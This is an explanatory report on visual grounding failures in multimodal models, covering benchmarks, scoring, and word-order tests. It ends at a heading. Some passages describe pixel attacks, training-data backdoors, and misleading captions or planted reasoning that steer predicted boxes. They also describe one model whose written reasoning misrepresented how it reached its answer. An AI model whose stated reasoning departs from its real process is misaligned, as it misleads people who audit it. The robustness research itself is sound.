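# Visual grounding failures in multimodal models: complex referring expressions and targeted perturbations

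## What visual grounding is and how it is scored

Visual grounding is the task of finding the region of an image that a phrase refers to. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the words "the cup left of the lamp", a system should return the cup's location, usually as a tight rectangle around it (a "bounding box"). The task has become a standard test for multimodal models, which are language models that also take images as input. In *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025) list practical uses in robot control and in software agents that operate web pages and phone apps, and note that a single grounding error can leave such an agent stuck.

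Current models score above 90% on older visual grounding tests but far lower on several newer ones. Small, deliberate changes to the words, pixels or training data can also move the box a model predicts. Interpreting these results requires some vocabulary and an understanding of what the scores measure.

### Referring expressions, targets and distractors

A referring expression is a phrase meant to pick out one object in an image, and that object is the target. The idea is older than the image datasets. Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, studied how a program should produce such phrases. They required a "distinguishing description": one that is true of the intended object and of no other object the hearer is attending to. In their formal version each object is a list of properties (type: dog, colour: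 black, size: small). Let r be the intended object and C the set of other objects in view. A set of properties L is a distinguishing description if

1. every property in L is true of r, and
2. for every object c in C, at least one property in L is false of c, and so rules c out.

In their example, the target is a small black dog alongside a large white dog and a small black cat. "The black dog" identifies the target, because "black" rules out the white dog and "dog" rules out the cat. "The small dog" also works, but "small" and "black" without the noun would fail, since the cat is both.

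Dale and Reiter count everything else in view as a potential distractor. Work on images mostly uses a narrower sense, which this report uses from here on. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a distractor as another object of the same category as the target. In a picture of one black dog and one white dog, the black dog's only distractor is the white dog. If a picture has only one dog, the word "dog" is enough to identify it, and every other descriptor (an identifying detail such as a colour, a position or a relation) is unnecessary. A hard distractor fits part of the expression but not all of it.

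The classic form of the task assumes that each expression fits exactly one object. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit call this a strong assumption that often fails in practice. Newer versions allow several matches or none, and when nothing in the image fits, the correct answer is to reject the expression.

### Three kinds of system

The first kind is a detector that matches the phrase to candidate boxes. *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known example. One network turns the image into more than 10,000 feature vectors, another turns the text into at most 256, and further layers mix the two. The detector then scores each image vector by its best match with any piece of the text, keeps the top 900 as candidates, and refines each candidate into a box with a score. For a referring expression it returns the box with the highest score, so it always returns a box, even when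 the phrase describes nothing in the picture. Because a vector needs to match only one piece of the text, the lamp in "the cup left of the lamp" can become a candidate as easily as the cup, and the later layers have to determine which of the two the phrase refers to.

Multimodal models instead write the box as text. The model cuts the image into small patches (for example, 14 by 14 pixels), turns each patch into a vector that the language model reads alongside the words, and then generates four numbers as part of its reply. Some models write ordinary digits, while others use dedicated position tokens. The model in *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 of these. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, uses a scale from 0 to 1000 whatever the image size, so in an image 840 pixels wide, an edge at pixel 210 becomes 250. This approach produces no list of scored candidates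 to inspect afterwards, but a model that answers in text can write that no such object exists, provided its training included such answers.

(Some multimodal models are poor at writing coordinates. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Dong and colleagues had a separate segmentation program put numbered marks on the objects, and the model only had to name a number.)

A third kind of system outputs a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. *GenSeg-R1* (2026) uses a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL to output a box and two points inside the object, which SAM 2, a segmentation model from Meta, then turns into a mask. *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares mask models with box models by drawing the tightest possible box around each mask and scoring that box.

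### Scoring a box

The usual score is based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the area they cover together. IoU is 0 when the boxes do not overlap and 1 when they are identical.

A true box that runs from (100,100) to (300,300) is 200 pixels on each side and has an area of 40,000. If a model predicts the same box shifted 50 pixels to the right, the overlap is 150 × 200 = 30,000 and the combined area is 40,000 + 40,000 − 30,000 = 50,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 100 pixels, the overlap drops to 20,000 and the combined area grows to 60,000, so the IoU is 0.33.

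Accuracy at 0.5, the standard measure, is the share of predictions whose IoU with the true region exceeds 0.5. The first prediction counts as correct and the second as wrong. A box of width w shifted sideways by d has an IoU of (w − d)/(w + d), so it passes if the shift is less than a third of the width, or up to 66 pixels for the 200-pixel box. Some papers also report accuracy at 0.75 and 0.9, which allow shifts of up to 28 and 10 pixels. The allowance also scales with the size of the object. A box 30 pixels wide fails at 0.5 after a shift of 10 pixels, which makes small objects harder for reasons unrelated to language.

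A fairly loose box passes at a threshold of 0.5, and many of the answers scored as correct are loose. According to *Chain-of-Caption* (2026), the model NVILA-8B has accuracy above 80% at 0.5 and below 5% at 0.9. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy drops less as the threshold rises. *LOCUS* (2026) reports 90.6% at 0.5, 81.4% at 0.75 and 61.9% at 0.9 on samples of RefCOCO, one of the older test sets.

The measure also combines two kinds of error, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in how well models follow a description. A tight box round the wrong dog typically has an IoU of 0 with the target, while a loose box round the right dog might have 0.45. Each counts as one wrong answer, so the overall score doesn't show which error occurred.

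### The RefCOCO family

Three test sets have dominated the field: RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. All of them use photographs from COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday scenes.

RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ came from a two-player game called ReferItGame. The first player sees a photograph with one object outlined and types a phrase for it. The second player sees the photograph and the phrase, without the outline, and clicks where they think the object is. If the click is correct, both players earn points and swap roles. *Referring Expression Comprehension* (2020), a survey, notes that photographs in the original game dataset sometimes held only one object of a kind, which encouraged short descriptions. The COCO-based successors used photographs with at least two objects of the same category, but the phrases stayed short. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) explains that players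 were most likely trying to be quick. It also reports that the RefCOCO+ game banned location words, so players had to describe appearance.

Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015) introduced RefCOCOg in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*. Paid online workers wrote the descriptions outside of a game, with no partner waiting, and other workers checked them by clicking on the object. The difference shows in three phrases for the same animal: "giraffe on left" in RefCOCO, "giraffe with lowered head" in RefCOCO+, and "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn" in RefCOCOg.

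The figures below, all from Chen and colleagues, cover the validation and test portions and include Ref-L4, the replacement they built. The last two columns give accuracy at 0.5 for CogVLM-Grounding, the best box-writing model in their comparison, before and after they removed faulty items.

| Test set | Expressions | Average words | Object categories | Faulty labels | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, cleaned |
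|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 21,586 | 3.6 | 71 | 14% | 92.4% | 94.6% |
| RefCOCO+ | 21,373 | 3.6 | 71 | 24% | 88.6% | 91.4% |
| RefCOCOg | 14,498 | 8.4 | 78 | 5% | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| Ref-L4 | 45,341 | 24.2 | 365 | – | 81.7% | – |

Distractors are also scarce. Dong and colleagues find only one in most images. The averages are higher (3.99 per image in RefCOCO, 3.96 in RefCOCO+ and 1.64 in RefCOCOg), presumably because a minority of crowded scenes raises the mean. They also find that a Qwen model's accuracy on these datasets falls as the number of distractors rises.

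Large models now commonly score above 90% on this family, and small ones come close. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports averages between 84.8% and 89.1% for models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. At each of the three sizes, the version with a thinking mode, which writes out reasoning before its answer, scores slightly lower than the version without one. This is perhaps unsurprising, since phrases like "giraffe on left" require little reasoning.

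Scores also depend partly on familiarity with the dataset. When Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Grounding DINO on no RefCOCO-family data, it reached 50.4% on RefCOCO's validation set. Adding the family's training data to the general mix raised that to 74.0%, and a final round of training on RefCOCO itself raised it to 89.2%. Training on a dataset's training set is legitimate, but a high score can then come partly from learning how its annotators talk and which objects they tend to choose. This applies to multimodal models too, since *LOCUS* notes that the Qwen models saw RefCOCO training data in pretraining. *LOCUS* also includes a comparison limited to targets that appear in none of the family's training sets, which removes 46.9% of the evaluation items.

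### Faulty labels, and Ref-L4

Chen and colleagues checked the validation and test sets by hand and flagged 3,054 annotations in RefCOCO, 5,201 in RefCOCO+ and 675 in RefCOCOg. The 2025 supplement to *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* illustrates three common types of error. Some expressions fit several objects in the image, such as "white couch" in a room with more than one, so they are not distinguishing descriptions in Dale and Reiter's sense. Some bounding boxes are badly drawn. Other expressions match nothing in the image or are too vague to identify an object, such as "next to him" or "yep".

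A model can legitimately score above 76% on RefCOCO+ despite the benchmark's 24% error rate. Removing the flagged items raised the accuracy of the retested models by only 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points. If the cleaned set is the original minus the flagged items, CogVLM-Grounding must have got about 80% of the faulty RefCOCO+ items right. Many of the faults are probably mild, since typos count as errors and a slightly misplaced box can still clear an IoU of 0.5. When a phrase fits two couches, a model can also guess, and having learned the annotators' habits may improve its guess. Whatever the reason, bad labels account for a few points, which matters most when comparing top models with close scores, such as 92% and 94%.

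The same researchers built Ref-L4 by combining their cleaned RefCOCO-family images with photographs from Objects365, a detection dataset with busier scenes and more kinds of object. They circled each target in red and asked GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, to describe it in detail. People corrected the descriptions, GPT-4 rephrased them, and people checked the rephrasings. The expressions are 3 to 117 words long, and a typical one mentions the target's colour, shape, position and surroundings.

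Chen and colleagues, in the 2025 workshop version of the paper, tested 24 models on Ref-L4. CogVLM-Grounding came first at 81.7%, about ten points below its RefCOCO score. Ref-L4 differs from RefCOCO in several ways, including its longer descriptions, but object size seems to explain a large part of the drop. ONE-PEACE, another of the models, scored 83.8% on large objects and 22.2% on small ones. Accuracy was also higher on the COCO photographs than on those from Objects365, which these models had seen less of in training.

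### What makes an expression complex

The length of an expression is a poor measure of its complexity. By Dale and Reiter's second condition, a descriptor helps identify the target only if it rules something out. If a picture contains only one dog, a twenty-word description of it rules out nothing that "dog" doesn't, and the extra words give a model more chances to find one it can match. Dong and colleagues observe that longer expressions in the RefCOCO family can yield higher accuracy for this reason.

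The number of relations in an expression is a better guide to difficulty. For "the red cup", a model has to find one object with one property. For "the cup left of the lamp", it has to find two objects and compare their positions. "The cup left of the lamp that stands behind the radio" involves three objects, and an error at any step is likely to make the answer wrong. According to *FORUM* (2026), a central difficulty of the task is that the target is defined by context, attributes and relations to other objects as well as by category.

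The difficulty of an expression also depends on look-alikes in the image. "The man in the red hat" is easy to find among men without hats, but harder when a second man wears a red scarf, because a model that matches only "man" and "red" can pick the wrong person. With enough of these hard distractors, even a short expression can require a model to check every word.

Negation ("the cup that is not on the tray") uses words to exclude what they would normally point to, so a model that simply looks for the things mentioned will be drawn to the tray. Negation is rare in the older tests. Dong and colleagues found explicit negation in 1.0% of RefCOCO expressions, 3.4% of RefCOCO+ and 1.4% of RefCOCOg.

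Finally, an expression can depend on knowledge that is not visible in the picture. To address this, Dale and Reiter added a third condition, that the hearer must know or easily perceive that the first two hold. Describing a machine part by its manufacturer fails this condition if the hearer would have to dismantle the part to find out who made it. A few test sets deliberately include expressions that depend on such knowledge. SK-VG, for instance, supplies background knowledge about the scene as an extra input.

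The five factors can vary independently, but most test sets increase several at once. A low score on a "complex" test is therefore not enough to attribute the failure to reasoning or to visual perception.

### How an input can be perturbed

A perturbation is a deliberate small change to the text or image, made to test or mislead the model. The simplest kind changes words. A researcher can shuffle them, delete a descriptor, or make an edit that moves the target: "the cup left of the lamp" and "the lamp left of the cup" contain the same words and refer to different objects. These tests show whether the model used the part that changed. (On RefCOCOg, models often do well with the word order destroyed.)

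Changes to an image's pixels are usually attacks. An image file stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255, and the perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to any of these values, written as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. People usually can't see the difference between the two images. Random changes of that size do little harm, so the attacker has to compute which changes to make. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's weights and uses them to work out whether raising or lowering each pixel value moves the output toward the desired result. The attacker then changes the values slightly and repeats the process until the changes reach the budget.

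The third kind of attack takes place during training. The attacker adds examples that pair a trigger, such as a small coloured patch or an odd word, with a wrong box. The trained model then has a backdoor, so it behaves normally on clean inputs but misplaces the box when the trigger is present. Scores on ordinary tests can stay high because those tests don't contain the trigger.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack only has to make the answer wrong, and by the arithmetic above, shifting a 200-pixel box 67 pixels sideways is enough. A targeted attack must move the prediction to a region the attacker chooses, which may be across the image. This is much harder, so success rates for the two kinds of attack are not comparable.

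## RefCOCOg with its words shuffled, edited or contradicted

A model can score well on RefCOCOg by using the whole expression, or by using a noun or two and guessing the rest, and the overall score doesn't show which it did. In studies from 2018, 2020 and 2026, researchers tried to distinguish the two by changing the text and keeping the photograph the same. The models in the first two studies are long obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. What those studies found about the dataset still matters, because people still report results on the same items.

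RefCOCOg suits this kind of test because its long expressions often mention a second object. *Latent Expression Generation for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2025) reports 95,010 expressions for 49,822 objects in 25,799 photographs, and describes two ways of splitting the data. In the Google split, some objects in a photograph can be used for training and others for validation. All three studies use a different split, which has a separate test set.

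### Training on damaged text

In *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) retrained two leading systems from scratch on damaged expressions. Both were designed to handle relations between objects. CMN splits an expression into a subject, a relation and an object, and looks for each part in the image. CNN+LSTM-MIL scores pairs of a possible target and a supporting object, and takes the best pair. Each system received the true boxes of the objects in the photograph and chose one, which is easier than the task today's models face because neither system had to draw a box.

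In one version, the researchers shuffled the words, which destroyed the syntax. In another, they kept only nouns and adjectives, which removed words like "behind" and "holding" that express most relations. In the harshest version, they deleted the expression and gave CMN only the image. They always changed the training and test text in the same way.

| Text in training and test | CMN | CNN+LSTM-MIL |
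|---|---|---|
| Full expression | 70.5% | 68.4% |
| All words, shuffled | 67.5% | 63.0% |
| Nouns and adjectives | 68.7% | 64.4% |
| Nouns | 64.2% | 59.7% |
| Adjectives | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| None | 41.1% | – |

Random choice would score 20.4%. Having the full expression adds 29.4 points to what CMN gets from the image alone, and the nouns and adjectives supply 27.6 of those points. That leaves 1.8 points for the verbs, the prepositions and the module that was supposed to interpret them. (CMN also did slightly better on nouns and adjectives than on the full set of words in random order. One possible reason is that the shorter list presumably kept its order, and the first noun in an English description usually names the target.)

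Cirik and colleagues also measured precision@k, the share of items for which the target is among a system's k highest-ranked boxes. Given only the image, CMN had the target in its top two boxes 73.1% of the time and in its top three 88.5%, compared with 40.3% and 55.7% for random choice. The target was slightly more likely to be in CMN's top two boxes without the expression than to be its top-ranked box with the expression.

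The likely target can be inferred from the image alone because Mao and colleagues annotated an object only if the photograph contained two to four of its type. A lone bench beside three suitcases, for example, is never the target. Some types of object rarely appear in groups, so they are almost never targets. Cirik and colleagues found that 43 of 90 object categories are the target less than 1% of the times they appear in an image. A system can learn to rule out those objects without reading the expression.

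To test how far this goes, they built a deliberately simple pipeline called Neural Sieves. The first sieve ranks the boxes using only the image. The second uses the expression only to identify the category of object it refers to, and keeps the boxes in that category. In a photograph of suitcases, a backpack and a bench, the first sieve drops the backpack and the bench, and the second keeps the suitcases. The target was in the pipeline's top two boxes for 84.2% of items and in its top three for 95.3%.

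But its first choice was right only 48.8% of the time, well below CMN's 70.5%. Knowing the category narrows the choice to a few similar objects, and choosing among them requires more of the expression. Much of that extra information seems to be in other nouns ("man", "hat") and adjectives, and little in the grammar that joins them.

Cirik and colleagues concluded that the two systems do not depend strongly on syntax, but their design supports a slightly different claim, which is about the dataset. A system retrained on shuffled text can adapt to it, so its score measures how much of RefCOCOg can be solved without word order. A system trained on ordinary sentences might still use their order, and finding out requires shuffling the words only at test time.

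### Shuffled words for models and people

Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020), in *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, trained four models on ordinary RefCOCOg text and then shuffled the test expressions. CMN fell from 69.4% to 66.4%, the same three points it had lost after retraining, so the earlier conclusion holds for CMN. MattNet, a more flexible relative of CMN, fell from 78.5% to 75.3%.

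ViLBERT, the most accurate of the four models, lost the most when the words were shuffled, dropping from 83.6% to 71.4%. It had learned from 3.3 million captioned images before training on RefCOCOg. A large loss is the better sign in this test, since a model that ignores word order would lose nothing. But a loss can also have other causes. GroundNet, which fell from 65.8% to 57.6%, relies on an external parser to work out the grammar of each expression, and shuffled text is probably nonsense to the parser whatever the expression was about.

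Akula and colleagues then gave the same task to people. They shuffled the words of all 9,602 expressions in the test set and showed each one to five paid online workers, along with its photograph and the boxes around the objects. An item counted as solved if at least three of the five picked a box that closely overlapped the true one. Workers would rarely reach that threshold by guessing, since each image had about eight boxes.

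People solved 8,034 of the items (83.7%), and the researchers called these expressions Ref-Easy. They called the remaining 1,568 (16.3%) Ref-Hard, and by this measure these are the expressions that depend on word order. The hard expressions average 10.2 words, against 8.0 for the easy ones, and are less often about people.

Faulty labels are unlikely to be the main reason items ended up in Ref-Hard. They could have inflated the set, because people can't find the target of a wrong description whatever the word order. But in a second check, which used 100 items from each set with the words in their proper order, people scored 98% on Ref-Easy and 95% on Ref-Hard.

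The 83.7% is harder to interpret. Akula and colleagues took it to mean that these items do not require reasoning about linguistic structure. That is plainly true of "A blue snowboard", which means the same thing in any order. But Ref-Easy also includes "The man with the glasses on", and a reader who sees "glasses the on man with the" can put the phrase back together and then use its structure. Success on shuffled text therefore shows that an item can be solved without the original word order, but solving it may still require syntax.

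The same doubt applies to any model that still performs well when the words are shuffled. It may be using a shortcut, such as matching nouns to objects, or it may be restoring the word order. Restoration was unlikely in the small systems of 2018 but is more plausible in a model built on a large language model. Dong and colleagues have since repeated word-order tests on newer models.

ViLBERT doesn't seem to have been good at restoring shuffled expressions. On a sample of 1,500 Ref-Easy items, shuffling cut its accuracy from 86.4% to 75.1%, although most people could solve the same items when shuffled. On Ref-Hard, its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 51.1%. If unfamiliar, garbled input explains the 11-point loss on Ref-Easy, then perhaps half of the 22-point loss on Ref-Hard has the same cause, and the rest comes from losing information carried by the word order.

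### Editing an expression so that its target changes

Shuffled text is unnatural, which is the source of most of these ambiguities. Akula and colleagues avoided it in their third test set by having people write new, grammatical expressions from nearly the same words. They named the set Ref-Adv. (The 2026 benchmark by Dong and colleagues has the same name but is a separate dataset.)

In one of their examples, a photograph contains a chair and a purse. The original expression is "A chair with a purse hanging from it", and the target is the chair.

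1. Workers see the words in random order, for instance "purse a from hanging it chair with a". The words mention a chair and a purse, and nothing indicates which of them is wanted. Most of the five workers choose wrongly, so the item goes into Ref-Hard.
2. The researchers take the object that people most often confused with the target, here the purse, and make it the new target. Three workers each write an expression for it that reuses at least three content words of the original. One writes "The purse which is hanging from a chair".
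3. Three more workers read the new expression and pick a box. It stays in the set if at least two of them pick the purse.

Both expressions contain "chair", "purse" and "hanging", and they describe the same physical arrangement. A model that only matches these words to objects has no reason to answer them differently. If it returns the chair both times, it gets the first right and the second wrong; if it returns the purse, the reverse. To get both right, it has to use something about how the words fit together. (InstanceBench, a newer benchmark, makes the opposite change and swaps one expression for another that has the same target.)

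The finished set has 3,704 expressions over 976 images, with an average length of 11.4 words. People scored 96% on a sample of 100.

| | Full test set | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 65.8% | 67.1% | 54.5% | 42.9% |
| CMN | 69.4% | 69.6% | 68.6% | 49.5% |
| MattNet | 78.5% | 81.0% | 65.9% | 54.6% |
| ViLBERT | 83.6% | 85.9% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| People (samples) | – | 98% | 95% | 96% |

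The models scored between 12.7 points (ViLBERT) and 23.9 points (MattNet) lower on the edited test set than on the full one. Most of this weakness doesn't show in the full test set's scores, because five of every six items come from Ref-Easy. ViLBERT's 72.0% on Ref-Hard lowers its overall score by only about two points.

CMN loses 19 points when the expression is edited to change the target. Without that result, it would seem to handle structure well, because it does almost as well on Ref-Hard as on Ref-Easy. A plausible explanation is that CMN learned which kinds of object tend to be targets, as in the image-only experiment. That would still help on Ref-Hard, whose items come from the same source as the training data, but would mislead the model when the edited expression asks for the purse.

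The loss is also harder to interpret because editing changes both the word order and the kind of object the expression refers to. One edited expression has a crowd as its target ("The crowd that the bus is in the middle of"), and a model could fail on it because crowds are rarely targets in its training data. This effect looks small for ViLBERT, whose score falls by only 1.1 points from Ref-Hard to the edited set, but it could be large for CMN and MattNet.

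Success on the edited set is also limited evidence. It requires sensitivity to word order or small words, but not an understanding of the relation. Choosing whatever the expression names first would solve both versions of the chair and purse example without any grasp of what "hanging from" means. The first noun is enough to identify the target in four of the eight pairs that Akula and colleagues print. In two more, the targets share a category and the first descriptor distinguishes them, as with a green couch across from a white one. The last two depend on negation ("The giraffe that is not eating leaves off the tree"), where a first-mention rule doesn't help.

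### Two attempts at a remedy

Akula and colleagues tried to make ViLBERT more sensitive to structure in two ways. The first was contrastive learning, which trains a model to separate correct pairings from incorrect ones. Let ℓ(i, e, b) be the model's loss when it should choose box b for expression e in image i, so that a lower value means a better fit. For each training example the researchers borrowed another expression e′, and another image i′ with its own box b′, from elsewhere in the same training batch. They then used this loss:

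F over e′ of [ℓ(i, e, b) − ℓ(i, e′, b) − τ]₊ + F over i′ of [ℓ(i, e, b) − ℓ(i′, e, b′) − τ]₊

Here [x]₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and τ is a margin. The first term penalises the model when a box fits its own expression worse than it fits a borrowed one by more than τ. The second term does the same for borrowed images. F is either the sum or the maximum over the borrowed examples.

The sum version raised accuracy on the edited set from 70.9% to 72.3%, and the maximum version raised it to 73.4%. Both lowered accuracy on Ref-Hard, from 72.0% to about 70.5%, and slightly on the full test set. Akula and colleagues suggest that the model lost some biases that the training and test sets share. The choice of borrowed expressions may also have limited the method. They were random captions of other objects, so the model could usually reject them by their nouns without using word order.

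The second remedy was to train ViLBERT on two tasks, alternating between RefCOCOg and about 1.4 million questions from GQA, a question-answering dataset. These questions depend on relations between objects, such as whether a boy in a red hat is standing next to a yellow bus. The two tasks shared most of the network's layers. Accuracy rose on every set, to 73.8% on Ref-Hard and 73.9% on the edited set.

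That is a gain of three points, when the model had trailed people by 25. It is also unclear whether the relational content of the questions caused the gain, because results from other training arrangements were inconsistent. When the researchers trained ViLBERT on the relational questions first and then on RefCOCOg, accuracy on the edited set didn't improve (70.8%). Training first on VQA, a general question-answering dataset, raised it to 73.0%, while alternating between VQA and RefCOCOg gave 70.8%.

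### Adding text that points the wrong way

The third intervention leaves the expression intact and puts misleading text next to it. It comes from *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, a 2026 conference paper about multimodal models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) to write out their reasoning. Most of its experiments use multiple-choice questions about images, but a smaller one, which the researchers call a proof of concept, uses the RefCOCOg test set of 9,602 expressions and 2,600 images.

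A program wrote the misleading text from the answer key. For each item it found the centre of the true box, decided whether the target was towards the left, right, top or bottom of the image, and named the opposite side. Suppose the expression is "girl with pink shirt eating at the table" and the girl is on the left. The text then took one of two forms:

- **A wrong caption.** The prompt opens with "This image features an object on the right side of the image", followed by the usual request for a box and the original expression.
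- **Wrong reasoning.** The model's own reply already begins with a thought, "I should focus on this object which is on the right side", and the model has to continue from there. Only the four models that developers had trained to reason in this format took this test.

The researchers reported the relative loss in each model's average IoU when the text was added. They also defined a "directional follow rate", the share of items on which the centre of the model's box shifted in the misleading direction when the text was added.

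For example, a model might normally put its box at 250 in an image 1,000 pixels wide. If the caption points to the right and the new box is at 700, the item counts as following. It also counts if the new box is at 255, because the definition sets no minimum shift, but not if the box stays at 250.

| Model | Accuracy at 0.5, no added text | IoU loss, wrong caption | Follow rate, wrong caption | IoU loss, wrong reasoning | Follow rate, wrong reasoning |
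|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova-SI | 89.7% | 2% | 0.26 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 6% | 0.34 | – | – |
| VLAA-Thinker | 86.1% | 6% | 0.31 | 22% | 0.40 |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.7% | 20% | 0.56 | – | – |
| SpaceR | 75.6% | 39% | 0.57 | 80% | 0.45 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 62.4% | 13% | 0.32 | 11% | 0.33 |
| Video-R1-7B | 49.7% | 52% | 0.70 | 19% | 0.40 |

Every model did worse with the wrong caption, but SenseNova-SI lost only 2% of its IoU while Video-R1-7B lost 52%. Model size can't explain the difference, because all seven models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

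Fine-tuning seems to strongly affect how much accuracy a model loses to misleading text, and it can make the loss smaller or larger. SenseNova-SI, a version of InternVL3-8B fine-tuned for spatial reasoning, lost far less than its parent, which lost 20%. The four reasoning models all descend from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost 6%. VLAA-Thinker matched that loss, and the other three lost more. SpaceR and Video-R1-7B had the largest losses, and their training drew heavily on video. They also find fewer targets than their parent when there is no misleading text, so the extra training may have weakened their grounding in general. Vision-R1-7B doesn't quite fit that explanation, because it has the second-lowest starting accuracy but a fairly small loss.

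The experiment has no baseline for the follow rates. Any change to a prompt can move a box slightly, and if every box moved at random, about half would move in the misleading direction, or fewer if some boxes stayed still. Video-R1-7B's rate of 0.70 is clearly more than random movement. The rates of 0.56 for InternVL3-8B and 0.57 for SpaceR are suggestive, and the rates near 0.3 are not evidence of steering. Testing a harmless caption of the same length would have shown how much movement to expect.

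With wrong reasoning, SpaceR's average IoU fell 80%, from about 0.69 to 0.14, yet only 45% of its boxes moved in the direction the reasoning named. With the wrong caption, it lost half as much, and its boxes moved in the named direction more often. So following the text's directions can't fully explain the larger loss. Perhaps the forced opening disrupted how the model writes coordinates, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

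### Whether a model that follows the text has failed to see

A model that puts its box on the wrong side after a misleading caption may have failed to find the target, or it may have found the target but followed the caption instead. The second is arguably not a fault, because people who add a remark about location to a request normally mean it to help. In *Chain-of-Caption*, combining several kinds of added context improved accuracy by 5% to 30% without retraining. A model that ignored all supplied text would lose that benefit.

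The caption in the RefCOCOg experiment is also not really false, since most photographs do have some object on the right side. It doesn't identify that object as the girl in the pink shirt, so a model could accept the caption and still find her on the left. Video-R1-7B sometimes responds to this example with a box over much of the right half of the picture. It seems to treat the caption, rather than the referring expression, as the request.

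The multiple-choice experiments give some evidence that models retain the visual information when a caption contradicts the image. Specific, contradictory captions, such as one giving the wrong number of chairs, lowered the probability that models assigned to the correct answer. Adding a disclaimer such as "But I could be wrong" reversed much of the drop, often bringing the probability back to near its normal level. The image hadn't changed, so the models must have been able to get the right answer from it all along. Nobody reported the same check on RefCOCOg, where it would have been just as informative.

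Wrong reasoning affects a model differently from other false statements, because the model receives it as something it has already concluded. Developers train these models to continue from their own reasoning, so a model that does this faithfully will go wrong when the reasoning is wrong. A model can also follow the false reasoning but reject it in the final answer. In one multiple-choice example, SpaceR started from a planted claim that some yellow apples were at the top of the picture, argued for it, and then gave the correct answer, "bottom right". Its reasoning would have misled anyone reading it to learn how the model had reached that answer.

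Training can reduce the effect of misleading captions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions that sometimes came with a correct caption or opening thought and sometimes with a wrong one, so that the model couldn't simply learn to trust or distrust all added text. Its accuracy with misleading captions rose close to its normal level on the multiple-choice tests, but its accuracy with wrong reasoning improved less. Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in random seed, sometimes more than between training mixtures.

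All seven models in the RefCOCOg experiment are small and open. The paper also ran its multiple-choice tests on closed models from OpenAI and Google, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were markedly more robust. These models often detected that a caption disagreed with the picture, but didn't resolve the conflict consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro sometimes followed the image and sometimes the text, and one closed model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit the caption.

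## The Ref-Adv benchmark and near-identical objects

The RefCOCOg experiments changed the text but not the photographs. The photograph also determines how much of an expression a model needs, because a descriptor helps identify the target only if another object in view lacks it. Dong and colleagues therefore built Ref-Adv (2026) from photographs that each contain at least three objects of the target's category. At least one of these objects, besides the target, fits most of the description.

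### Why a longer expression can be easier

Suppose a shelf holds two mugs, and a model is asked to find "the blue striped mug with the chipped handle". If the other mug is red, plain and undamaged, any one of the three descriptors rules it out, so the model can overlook the stripes and the chip and still answer correctly.

Now suppose there are three other mugs: a blue striped one with an intact handle, a plain blue one with a chipped handle, and a red striped one with a chipped handle. Each fits two of the three descriptors, so a model that overlooks any one descriptor can't tell the target from one of these mugs. For example, if it overlooks the stripes, the plain blue mug also fits.

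To illustrate the difference with a toy model, suppose the model uses each descriptor with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and then guesses among the mugs it hasn't ruled out. With the three look-alikes, missing k descriptors leaves 1 + k mugs, so the model picks the right one with probability 1/(1 + k).

| Expression | Other mugs | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "the blue mug" | One (red, plain, undamaged) | 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 85% |
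| "the blue striped mug with the chipped handle" | One (red, plain, undamaged) | 1 − 0.3³/2 = 99% |
| "the blue striped mug with the chipped handle" | Three look-alikes | 0.343 + 0.441/2 + 0.189/3 + 0.027/4 = 63% |

The longer expression is the easier one when there is one other mug, but the same eight words become much harder when there are three look-alikes. Dong and colleagues call the easy case a "grounding shortcut". They object to a dataset with expressions of 90 words or more because it has far more descriptors than distractors, so most of the text is unnecessary.

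Scores on real test sets also do not track expression length. *ReferFlow* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) compared open models on several of these sets. The table gives accuracy at 0.5 for two general models and for WeDetect-Ref, a small specialised grounding model, with the test sets ordered by expression length.

| Test set | Average words | Qwen3.5-27B | InternVL3.5-38B | WeDetect-Ref |
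|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 3.6 | 92.5% | 90.4% | 94.2% |
| RefCOCO+ | 3.6 | 89.6% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| RefCOCOg | 8.4 | 90.6% | 89.8% | 92.1% |
| Ref-Adv (2026) | 11.5 | 66.7% | 57.6% | 52.5% |
| Ref-L4 | 24.2 | 90.2% | 85.5% | 93.9% |

The three models score between 23 and 41 points higher on Ref-L4 than on Ref-Adv (2026), although Ref-L4's expressions are twice as long. Longer expressions would be expected to lower scores, so length can't explain the gap. Familiarity with the images may explain some of it, because Ref-L4 shares many photographs with the RefCOCO family.

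### Building an item

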